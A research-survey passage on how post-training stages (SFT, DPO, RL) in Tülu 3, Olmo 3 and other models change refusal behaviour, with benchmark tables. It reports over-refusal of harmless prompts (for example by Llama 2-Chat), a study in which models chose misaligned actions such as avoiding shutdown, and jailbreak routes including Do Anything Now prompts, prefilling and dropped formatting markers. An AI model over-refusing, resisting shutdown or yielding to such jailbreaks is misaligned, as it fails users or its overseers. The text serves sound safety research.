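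NVIDIA's recent recipes also include steps to improve the answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes adding safety instructions around unsafe prompts and filtering the answers with a classifier, much like Llama 2-Chat's safety context distillation. For the next model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes first sorting each prompt by the type of response the safety guidelines call for.

The base model affects how many safety examples a team needs. Meta deliberately left toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining data and observed that models trained on less heavily filtered text needed fewer safety examples later. Exposure to hateful text may make it easier for a model to learn what to refuse. The share of safety data that worked for Llama 2 could therefore be too small for a base model trained on cleaner text.

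The right amount of safety data also depends on whether the model will be fine-tuned again. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) varied the safety share in SFT for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, then fine-tuned the models again. A larger share made both models safer at first, but it did more to preserve their safety through the second round of training. At very high shares, adding more safety data made the models no safer right after SFT, and their answers to ordinary prompts matched the reference answers noticeably less well. A team that tests its model only after SFT could therefore conclude that it has enough safety data, then find after the next stage that it needed more.

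## Do later training stages weaken the refusals learned in SFT?

Later stages often weaken refusals, mostly of disguised harmful requests and mostly during preference training. The Allen Institute for AI has published safety scores for each stage of two recipes, Tülu 3 and the later Olmo 3. In both, models that refused most harmful prompts after SFT usually refused fewer disguised ones by the end of training. RL had mixed effects. Models that refused little after SFT became safer in the later stages.

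### Tülu 3's scores from stage to stage

Lambert and colleagues ran their six safety tests on the checkpoint from each stage.

| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B, safety average | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 8B, Do Anything Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| 405B, safety average | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

The 8-billion-parameter model's average score across six tests fell by 7.6 points in all, 5.9 of them during DPO. More than half of the total drop comes from the Do Anything Now test, where the score fell by 26.3 points, lowering the average by 4.4 points.

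The model's XSTest score rose from 90.4 to 93.3 over the same stages, which means it handled about 13 more of the 450 prompts correctly. Since the model was refusing less elsewhere, the gain probably came from XSTest's harmless prompts. Later training seems to have made the model more willing to answer in general, including both harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process, and jailbreaks it should refuse.

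The finished 70-billion-parameter model scores 88.3. The 405-billion-parameter model lost only 2.2 points in DPO and regained 1.2 in RL, but it started 5.4 points below the 8-billion-parameter model. The stages after SFT raised the 405-billion-parameter model's average on the other tests from 76.3 to 80.0 and its AlpacaEval score from 30.4 to 51.4, so a team would have good reasons to keep them.

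### What Tülu 3's preference pairs reward

The DPO stage used 271,409 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model. In each mix, 116,355 pairs reuse prompts from SFT, including safety prompts. Both models therefore continued to train on safety prompts after SFT, but with a different training signal.

In SFT, the model learned to imitate refusals that another model had written for that purpose. The team then built the preference pairs with an updated version of the UltraFeedback method, which Zephyr had also used. GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness but not for harmlessness, so a fluent answer to a harmful request could again score higher than a refusal.

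A different judge would probably not have helped much. Lambert and colleagues trained models on 10,000 prompts rated by five different judges, and the safety scores ranged only from 61.6 to 62.8. They did not test what would happen if the judge also rated harmlessness.

The team's method for choosing its data mix also gave safety little weight. It looked for the highest average over its development tests, where safety counts as one score in twelve. A mix that lowers safety by 5.9 points still has a higher average if it raises each of the other eleven scores by 0.6 points. One trial mix with extra CoCoNot prompts averaged 61.17, compared with 62.27 for the best mix, although the two differed in other ways too. The final mixes have no separate CoCoNot set.

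Tülu 3's RL stage then rewarded only answers that a program could verify. DeepSeek-R1's final RL stage, by contrast, included a safety reward model.

### Safety data in each stage of Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of chat model at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Both are trained with SFT, DPO and RL on a collection of datasets called Dolci. Dolci's safety prompts come from the same three sources as Tülu 3's: CoCoNot, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix.

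| Stage | Safety prompts | All prompts | Safety share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Think 7B, SFT | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
| Think, DPO | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Think, RL | No separate set | 104,869 | Not reported |
| Instruct, SFT | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Instruct, DPO | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |
| Instruct, RL | No separate set | 171,950 | Not reported |

Safety data makes up a larger share of the preference data than of the SFT data in both branches, so if DPO weakens refusals, a shortage of safety prompts is unlikely to be the cause.

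The answers in the SFT data are a more likely explanation. For the Think models, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning and answers to the safety prompts. For the Instruct models, the team replaced answers from older OpenAI models with new ones from GPT-4.1. Instruct training also starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, so an Instruct model has been trained on safety data twice by the end of its SFT.

Most preference pairs in Tülu 3 needed a judge, but many in Olmo 3 do not. Their chosen answers come from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and their rejected answers from a weak one, Qwen3 0.6B. This method, delta learning, assumes the larger model's answer is better. That is usually true for maths problems, but on a harmful prompt the larger model may simply give more competent help. The Instruct data also includes pairs built by having GPT-4.1 judge four answers using UltraFeedback's instructions, with the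 best as chosen and the worst as rejected.

### Olmo 3's scores from stage to stage

The table follows the Instruct models. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: RL | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Six-test safety average | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Do Anything Now, refused | 90.0 | 82.9 | 75.2 | 93.6 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
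| WildJailbreak, harmful refused | 80.9 | 72.5 | 69.1 | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless answered | 88.1 | 96.4 | 98.0 | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| HarmBench, no harmful output | 87.7 | 94.3 | 94.9 | 90.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 |
| StrongReject | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.1 | 95.5 | 89.3 | 91.7 |

Most of the change doesn't show in the averages. During DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's average hardly moved, but its refusals of disguised harmful prompts in WildJailbreak fell by 8.4 points, while its answers to disguised harmless ones rose by 8.3. The larger model's refusals of the harmful prompts fell much further, by 32.0 points, while its answers to the harmless ones rose by only 12.7.

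Fewer refusals don't always mean more harm. WildGuard, the classifier used for most of these tests, can separately label whether an answer is a refusal and whether it is harmful. Ettinger and colleagues use the refusal label for Do Anything Now and WildJailbreak but the harm label for HarmBench. A model that answers a jailbreak prompt without saying anything dangerous fails the first two tests but would pass HarmBench. HarmBench scores rose during DPO at both sizes, so some of the lost refusals may have become harmless answers.

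Results on StrongReject, a benchmark the team did not use during development, suggest that DPO weakened some refusals. Scores fell during DPO by 4.3 points for the smaller model and 6.2 for the larger one. The benchmark's prompts use 37 jailbreak techniques, and a classifier judges how far each answer goes in giving forbidden help.

The Think models' safety scores, by contrast, rose after SFT. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 65.8 after SFT to 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after RL, and the larger model's rose from 64.8 to 65.3 and then 68.8. After SFT, the Think models had far fewer refusals to lose than the Instruct models. The larger Think model refused 17.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, compared with 83.5% for the larger Instruct model. The answers it was trained on came from DeepSeek-R1, and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 refused only 13.7%.

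Ettinger and colleagues later extended the larger Think model's RL stage from 750 to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The model's safety average rose to 83.6. It refused 71.7% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, up from 25.6%, and wrongly refused 7.7% of the harmless ones, up from 0.3%.

That result is surprising because the stage had no dedicated safety set. One possible cause is the chat part of the RL data, which includes 7,129 prompts from Tülu 3's SFT collection. A judge model scored the chat model's answers against reference answers from the same collection. If a reference answer was a refusal, refusing would have earned a high reward, even though the judge's instructions mention qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and creativity but not harmlessness.

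### Twelve checkpoints on other tests

Latif, Dailey and colleagues tested twelve of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (November 2026), using two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. They sampled one answer per prompt, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each one gave substantive harmful help. The table gives the share of final answers the model judged unsafe.

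| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT removed most of the unsafe answers, and later stages brought back only a small share of them. Still, the Instruct model's unsafe rate on AILuminate doubled between SFT and the end of training. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and RL then lowered it on SORRY-Bench.

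For the Think branch, this conflicts with Ettinger and colleagues' finding that safety improved during DPO. The prompts and judges differ, and their average rose by only 1.9 points, so it remains uncertain whether DPO made the 7-billion-parameter Think model safer or less safe.

Olmo's Think models gave more unsafe answers than its Instruct models at every matching training stage. Reasoning itself may account for part of the gap. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, which lets users turn reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Turning it on raised the unsafe rate at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. But the two Olmo branches also differ in the source of their safety answers and the number of rounds of safety data they received, and Latif and colleagues warn against attributing the gap to reasoning training alone.

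Ettinger and colleagues also trained RL-Zero models by running RL directly on the base model, with no SFT to teach refusals. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate was 10.3% after RL on instruction-following, 20.2% on a mixture of tasks, 25.7% on code, 35.1% on maths and 55.7% on general chat. The base model's rate was 39.0%, so only RL on general chat made the model less safe on this test. A base model often doesn't answer the question it is given, and rewarding good chat answers may simply have made it better at giving harmful help.

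### Which explanations have experimental support?

The idea that preference pairs teach compliance has the best support, at least for Olmo 3. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, audited the Dolci preference data in June 2026. They used a sparse autoencoder to find recognisable features in each chosen and rejected answer, then worked in four steps:

1. Group features that tend to occur together.
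2. Group preference pairs whose answers cover similar topics, ignoring which answer was chosen.
3. Within each group of pairs, measure whether a feature appears more often in chosen or rejected answers, and compare this with the rest of the dataset.
4. Keep only differences that point the same way in two separate halves of the data.

The second step lets the audit detect groups of similar requests whose labels favour helping over refusing. The audit found several examples that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests.

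Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after DPO. The audit's predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed. In one published example, the SFT model refuses an unsafe request and redirects the user, while the DPO model largely complies but adds a disclaimer.

The same pattern appeared in four models, two Olmo and two Llama, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each refused fewer harmful, borderline and harmless requests after DPO than after SFT. When Bhalla and colleagues changed the training signal during DPO, they could restore refusals of harmful requests. This is experimental evidence that Dolci's preference signal causes the drop in refusals, but it doesn't show which part of the method for building preference pairs is responsible.

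Ettinger and colleagues' scores suggest that DPO may weaken refusals when the chosen answers come from a model less safe than the one being trained. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3 32B refused 25.7% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts. The larger Instruct model refused 83.5% before DPO, where many of the chosen answers came from Qwen3, and 51.5% afterwards. The larger Think model started DPO with a lower safety average than Qwen3 32B in reasoning mode (64.8 against 69.0), and its average did not fall. Both results fit this explanation, but DPO also depends on the content of the rejected answers, and nobody has reported rerunning the stage with chosen answers from a safer model.

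For Tülu 3, the explanation based on the judge's criteria is still an inference from the timing of the loss and the way the preference pairs were made. Testing this directly would mean adding a harmlessness rating, rebuilding the pairs and repeating DPO.

There is weaker evidence for the idea that RL erodes refusals because it rewards only other tasks. The table shows how the safety averages changed in each stage.

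| Model | Change in DPO | Change in RL |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tülu 3 8B | −5.9 | −1.7 |
| Tülu 3 405B | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | +0.4 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | −3.2 | +0.6 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | +1.9 | +3.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | +0.5 | +3.5 |

Safety rose in four of the six RL stages. If training on other tasks generally weakened refusals, Olmo 3's models should have lost the most safety, because their RL has no KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. RL may still reduce safety in small models, since both declines occurred in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

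Later training might also weaken kinds of good behaviour that the safety data doesn't cover. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their own 6.9-billion-parameter models on Olmo 3's SFT and DPO data. They measured how often the models chose a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, in written scenarios. One model, which had seen many stories of well-behaved AI systems in pretraining, chose misaligned actions slightly more often after SFT and DPO than before. Tice and colleagues attribute this to Olmo 3's safety data covering misuse and toxicity rather than deception or power-seeking. They did not test that explanation by changing the safety data, and they measured the models' choices rather than refusals.

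### Remedies at the preference stage

Bhalla and colleagues' most successful remedy was reward shaping, which subtracts credit for an unwanted trait:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,s(x,y).$$

Here $r$ is the reward implied by the preference data, $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. The researchers read $s$ from the model's internal activity.

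Suppose the preference pairs imply a reward of 2 for complying with a harmful request and 1 for refusing it, and the trait score for compliance is 0.9 for the complying answer and 0.1 for the refusal. After subtracting $\lambda$ times the trait score from each reward, complying still leads by 1.1 to 0.9 when $\lambda = 1$, but refusing leads by 0.8 to 0.2 when $\lambda = 2$. A large enough correction can therefore teach refusal even when the labels favour compliance.

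Across the four models, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of the accuracy that DPO had added. Raising $\lambda$ increased refusals but reduced accuracy somewhat, so a team can adjust $\lambda$ to choose the balance between them.

Filtering out the offending pairs is simpler, but it can only stop the model from learning the unwanted behavior, and it can miss related examples. Bhalla and colleagues removed pairs that taught the model to write questionable fan fiction, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found a larger set of similar examples in the SFT data, which they had not filtered.

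Activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activity in a particular direction during training, gave mixed results. Pushing towards refusal while the model processed the chosen answers made the same push less effective later. Applying the push to the rejected answers, some of which were refusals of harmful requests, worked better. The team dropped a fourth method, which added to the training prompt an instruction explaining the unwanted behaviour, because it gave no consistent improvement.

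Another option is to build safety pairs from a model's own answers. Hugging Face's constitutional experiment did something close to this, and on its ten test prompts the model was as safe after DPO as after SFT. But the experiment didn't include a model trained with constitution data in SFT but not in DPO.

The BFPO experiments of Zhang, Torr and colleagues support the related remedy of further preference training on prompts that have drawn harmful answers from the model. With its explicit safety labels, BFPO increased harmless answers more than twice as much as ordinary DPO did.

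Using the model's own answers doesn't help if the labels are wrong. Tülu 3's preference data already included 19,444 pairs in which one answer came from the SFT model, and this kind of data improved the average score. But GPT-4o rated those answers by the same four qualities, so the preferred answer could still be a harmful one.

A team can also repair a model after all the other stages. Latif and colleagues tried this on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with only 30 training prompts. Their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores each copy's answers, and moves the weights towards the copies that did better, with a pull back towards the original weights. For a harmful request, the reward is

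$$r = 0.75\,\frac{5-g_{\text{ans}}}{4} + 0.25\,\frac{5-g_{\text{tr}}}{4},$$

where a judge grades the final answer and the visible reasoning from 1 (no harmful help) to 5 (complete help). A model that refuses after working out the full instructions in its reasoning would get 0.75 instead of 1. For harmless requests, the reward depends on helpfulness, which discourages blanket refusal.

The researchers give the model a safety instruction during this training and remove it for testing, much as in safety context distillation. Latif and colleagues report fewer unsafe outputs and little loss of maths accuracy. The same Claude model was the judge in both training and the final test, so the trained model may partly have learned to satisfy that judge.

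Most of these remedies have been tested only in English. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found that the finished 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct model gave no unsafe answers to 200 HarmBench prompts in English, but complied with 13.7% of variants in other languages. They turn a harmful prompt into a template, translate it, and fill the gaps with either harmful or harmless terms, which produces closely matched prompts to refuse and to answer. Training on this data improved resistance to attacks and reduced false refusals across languages. But human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels, so training a model to answer every prompt labelled harmless could weaken its refusals again.

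## How often do the resulting models refuse and comply on the same tests?

No published comparison seems to score all the main recipes on one test with one judge. The closest are XSTest and SORRY-Bench, which cover the 2023 models, and the six tests that Lambert and colleagues ran on Tülu 3 and its competitors. Llama 2-Chat refuses nearly all harmful requests and many harmless ones, while Zephyr and the first Mistral Instruct comply with most harmful requests. Tülu 3 refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, but some of its tests closely resemble its training data.

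### XSTest: Llama 2-Chat, Mistral and GPT-4

*XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts of ten types, such as words with two meanings and violence in video games. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process became one about killing a person. Every prompt is a single English question.

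Three of the researchers labelled the answers by hand, with two labels for each prompt. They separated full refusals from partial ones, which mix refusing and answering. One partial refusal warned against the harm in killing time at an airport and then suggested ways to pass the time. Depending on the model, the two labels agreed for 93.8% to 98.4% of prompts.

| Model | Harmless: full refusal | Harmless: partial refusal | Unsafe: full refusal | Unsafe: partial refusal | Unsafe: full compliance |
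|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, default system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% | 64.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Meta had stopped recommending the default system prompt by then, so the second row better reflects how Meta advised people to use Llama 2-Chat. Even in that row, the model fully or partly refused almost three in ten harmless prompts. It fully refused most often when a safe setting made an alarming word harmless, doing so for 15 of those 25 prompts. It also declined to help someone beat their partner at checkers.

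GPT-4's errors were much more concentrated. Thirteen of its 16 full refusals of harmless prompts concerned private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. It fully refused 1.3% of the other 225 harmless prompts.

Röttger and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to react to particular words rather than to the whole question. Llama 2-Chat is ten times the size of the Mistral model and generally more capable, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain its extra refusals. They couldn't check their suspicion against the training data because neither company had released it. The WildJailbreak experiments support the idea, since models trained without harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones refused far more of those harmless prompts.

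Mistral's safety prompt brought the model close to Llama 2-Chat on unsafe requests, but the model still gave seven full answers, including instructions for theft and fraud. Mistral had reported that the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in the company's own test. The prompt also worked unevenly, as the model refused to justify discrimination against Romani people but argued for discrimination against disabled people.

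XSTest's unsafe prompts are mainly useful for identifying models that answer everything. They are short and direct, so Llama 2-Chat's perfect record on them is weak evidence of how it handles disguised requests.

### SORRY-Bench and HarmBench: Zephyr and its contemporaries

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, tested 56 models, including Zephyr, on 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories. They counted an answer as compliance if it contained substantial content that directly helped with the request, even if it came with disclaimers. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 on 2,640 human labels to judge the answers.

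The table gives the share of requests each model complied with. Dolphin belongs to Eric Hartford's uncensored family.

| Model | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 12.27% | 2.8% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 13.86% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 14.55% | 2.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 67.05% | 46.3% |
| Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral | 85.00% | Not reported |
| Zephyr-7B | 87.50% | 65.8% |
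| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 90.23% | Not reported |

Xie and colleagues took the HarmBench figures from HarmBench's published results. They strongly caution against comparing rates across benchmarks, because the prompts, settings and definitions of harm differ. But on both tests, Llama 2-Chat complied much less often than Mistral v0.2, and Mistral v0.2 complied much less often than Zephyr. Zephyr complied slightly more often than Dolphin, although Zephyr's developers didn't set out to make an uncensored model.

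The SORRY-Bench rates need some interpretation because the benchmark defines unsafe requests broadly. Of its 44 categories, 24 cover hate speech and help with crimes or other legal wrongs. The other 20 include political campaigning, advice on adult content, and legal and medical questions, which many developers want their models to answer. Most of the 56 models readily gave legal advice.

Llama 2-Chat 70B complied with 54 requests, all of which could have come from the 200 in those milder categories. Zephyr complied with 385, so even if that included all 200 milder requests, it complied with at least 185 of the 240 serious ones, or 77%. For Mistral v0.1, the minimum is 82%. Zephyr and Mistral v0.1 both complied with every request in some categories that other models usually refuse, such as harassment.

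A higher compliance rate can also reflect a deliberate policy change. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 30% of the requests, compared with 11% for a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Xie and colleagues attribute much of the rise to OpenAI's newer guidelines, which allow more discussion of sensitive topics. The rate for Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model rose from 12% for Llama 2 to 35% for Llama 3. Meta had added borderline prompts to Llama 3's training data to reduce false refusals, which may explain part of the increase.

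The rate also depends on how the tester runs the model. Adding a safety prompt cut Llama 2-Chat 70B's rate from 12% to 4%. Leaving out the formatting markers that Meta used around messages in training raised it to 28%, and a prefilling attack raised it to 70%. Anyone who downloads the weights controls all of these settings, so the 12% describes ordinary use, not what a determined user could get.

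Llama 2-Chat was also among the safest models of its time in Meta's own human ratings, published with the model in July 2023. Annotators rated answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts on a five-point scale, and Touvron and colleagues counted the two lowest ratings as violations. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was similar to or lower than those of the other models tested, including ChatGPT, Falcon and Vicuna. A safe but unhelpful answer got a 3, so a model that refused everything would have had no violations. Touvron and colleagues also acknowledge that their content standards probably favoured Llama 2-Chat.

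### Tülu 3 and its competitors

The safety average for Tülu 3 gives six tests equal weight.

| Test | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| HarmBench | 321 | 0 |
| XSTest | 200 | 250 |
| WildGuardTest | 754 | 971, apparently not scored |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 | 0 |
| Do Anything Now | 300 | 0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 2,000 | 210 |

Lambert and colleagues describe WildGuardTest as 1,725 items and report how often a model refuses. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a platform for testing models, uses 754 harmful WildGuard prompts to test safety and 971 harmless ones to test for false refusals, which add up to the same total. Lambert and colleagues almost certainly scored only the harmful prompts, because Tülu 3 8B scores 98.5%, and a model that refused nearly all of the 971 harmless prompts would be unlikely to do well on XSTest.

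Harmless prompts therefore have little effect on the average. Because the tests are weighted equally, each prompt in a small test also counts for more than one in a large test. One Do Anything Now prompt counts as much as 2.5 of WildGuardTest's harmful prompts.

Higher scores are better in the next two tables. The last row leaves out WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest because Tülu 3 was trained on other parts of the datasets they come from.

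| Test | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Ministral 8B Instruct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench | 94.7 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 53.4 |
| XSTest | 93.3 | 92.7 | 91.8 | 85.6 |
| WildGuardTest | 98.5 | 86.2 | 85.0 | 68.1 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 85.5 | 78.8 | 71.0 | 63.3 |
| Do Anything Now | 62.0 | 45.0 | 61.7 | 16.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 78.8 | 65.6 | 56.2 | 50.7 |
| Mean of six | 85.5 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 56.2 |
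| Mean of four | 83.9 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 54.6 |

Tülu 3 8B scores highest on every test, and it still leads without the two related tests. But on XSTest it beats Meta's model by only three prompts out of 450, so its advantage is almost entirely in refusing.

Some of those extra refusals concern minor harms. The published rates for each type of harm imply that Tülu 3 8B refused 38 more HarmBench prompts than Llama 3.1 8B, and 20 of the 38 asked for copyrighted text. Requests for copyrighted text also lowered DeepSeek-R1's HarmBench score. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 each refused 97.6% of the prompts about chemical and biological weapons and drugs.

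| Test | Tülu 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | Nemotron 70B | Hermes 3 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench | 97.8 | 80.6 | 86.3 | 84.4 | 54.7 |
| XSTest | 92.4 | 87.1 | 93.6 | 92.0 | 89.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 98.9 | 81.3 | 93.1 | 84.9 | 66.6 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 86.7 | 71.0 | 89.8 | 60.5 | 56.3 |
| Do Anything Now | 67.7 | 80.0 | 93.3 | 36.3 | 26.7 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 86.2 | 59.2 | 66.0 | 56.1 | 53.8 |
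| Mean of six | 88.3 | 76.5 | 87.0 | 69.0 | 57.9 |
| Mean of four | 86.2 | 79.7 | 90.8 | 68.3 | 56.8 |

At this size, Tülu 3 leads Qwen by 1.3 points with the two related tests included and trails by 4.6 points without them. Excluding them may underrate Tülu 3, since learning to refuse new prompts of a familiar kind is a real skill. But a lead that depends on these two tests doesn't count as evidence of a better recipe.

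The other four models in this table all derive from Llama 3.1 70B, so differences in pretraining can't explain the gaps between them. Hermes 3, whose developers removed refusals from its data, averages 30 points below Tülu 3. But it still refused most of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Its score means it handled about 402 prompts correctly, so it must have refused at least 152 of the 200 unsafe ones, or 76%. Hermes 3 falls behind mostly on the jailbreak tests and HarmBench.

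NVIDIA made Nemotron by training Meta's finished chat model further for helpfulness. Nemotron scores higher than Meta's model on HarmBench and XSTest but 43.7 points lower on the Do Anything Now jailbreak test. Tülu 3's preference training similarly improved its handling of XSTest but weakened its resistance to the same jailbreaks.

Tülu 3's advantage over Meta's models disappears at the largest size. Tülu 3 405B averages 86.7 and Llama 3.1 405B Instruct averages 86.8. Hermes 3 405B scores 65.8, DeepSeek-V3 72.2 and GPT-4o 90.9. Lambert and colleagues don't break these averages down by test, so it isn't clear whether the two leading open models make the same kinds of error.

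### Newer models and newer tests

In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested both DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 on a set of prompts modelled on XSTest. They had language models draft the prompts and then corrected them by hand, ending up with 340 harmless and 240 unsafe ones. They also judged the answers by hand, using XSTest's three labels.

DeepSeek-R1 fully refused 1.2% of the harmless prompts and partly refused 2.7%, while Llama 3.3 fully refused 2.0% and partly refused 3.4%. These rates are far below Llama 2-Chat's on XSTest, but the newer models were also less strict with unsafe prompts. DeepSeek-R1 complied with about 45 of the 240 unsafe prompts and Llama 3.3 with about 39. Some of these prompts involve role play, which may make them harder to recognise as unsafe than the ones in XSTest.

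DeepSeek-R1 did worse in longer conversations. Yuan and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, such as a magical world or an ethics course, with 20 prompts each. All the prompts are harmless within their scenario, but many would be unsafe outside it. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered only a little over 60% of the prompts on average. Röttger and colleagues point out that refusing some requests in fictional settings may be a reasonable trade-off for stopping simple jailbreaks, so a developer might not consider all of these refusals mistakes.

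*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audits 21 models and finds almost no correlation between false refusals and compliance with harmful requests ($r=-0.032$). The Hindi model Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones.

Adding refusals to a given model may still make it refuse more safe requests. Better models can both comply with fewer harmful requests and refuse fewer safe ones, so comparing different models in an audit could hide a trade-off within each model. With only 21 models, the data would also fit a moderate correlation in either direction.

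The audit used prompts from OR-Bench, a large benchmark for false refusals, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge. Llama 3 8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.30% of harmful ones. On SORRY-Bench, the Llama 3 8B chat model complied with 22% of requests, so a rate of unsafe compliance is hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

Even tests of the same error can give conflicting results. *aiXamine* (2026), a later edition of the platform's results, ranks models by how readily they answer harmless requests. Llama 3.3 70B ranks first among the open-weight models. OpenAI's open-weight models with 120 and 20 billion parameters do well on most of these tests but notably badly on OR-Bench.

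Deniz and colleagues explain that the platform's XSTest score also includes the unsafe prompts, so a model can lose points in the false refusal category for answering a harmful request.

### Placing the recipes by their two error rates

XSTest comes closest to allowing a comparison between the 2023 models and Tülu 3. Lambert and colleagues report only overall accuracy, but one can calculate the same figure from Röttger and colleagues' hand labels. The result is a range because partial refusals can count as either refusals or compliance.

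| Model | XSTest accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, default system prompt | 66.9–78.7% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, no system prompt | 83.6–91.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, no system prompt | 65.6–70.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, safety prompt | 88.0–89.1% |
| GPT-4 | 95.1–95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 92.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.3% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 92.4% |

Humans judged the first five rows and WildGuard judged the last three, so differences of a few points mean little. But Tülu 3 clearly does better on this test than Mistral v0.1 without a system prompt or Llama 2-Chat with its original system prompt.

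Overall accuracy still doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. Tülu 3 8B got about 30 of the 450 prompts wrong. If all 30 were harmless prompts, its false refusal rate would be 12%, and if all were unsafe prompts, its unsafe compliance rate would be 15%. The next table places each recipe by its two rates. Both rates for a model come from the same test, and where the testers counted partial refusals separately, the table counts only full refusals and full compliance.

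| Model | Test | Unsafe compliance | False refusal |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, no system prompt | XSTest | 0% | 14.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, no system prompt | XSTest | 64.0% | 0.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | SORRY-Bench | 87.5% | Not measured |
| Tülu 3 8B | XSTest | At most 15% | At most 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yuan and colleagues' test | 18.7% | 1.2% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | WildJailbreakTest | 30.9% | 2.0% |
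| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | WildJailbreakTest | 28.3% | 7.7% |

Only rows with the same test can be compared directly. Olmo 3's rates look worse than Tülu 3's mainly because the requests in WildJailbreakTest are disguised, while those in XSTest are direct. WildJailbreakTest also counts any answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, even if the answer is harmless.

No false refusal rate is available for Zephyr because SORRY-Bench and HarmBench contain only harmful requests. Its rate is probably low, like that of Mistral v0.1, which has the same base model and similar results on SORRY-Bench. But some models, such as Airavata, often refuse harmless requests and also often comply with harmful ones, so Zephyr's high compliance rate doesn't prove that its false refusal rate is low.

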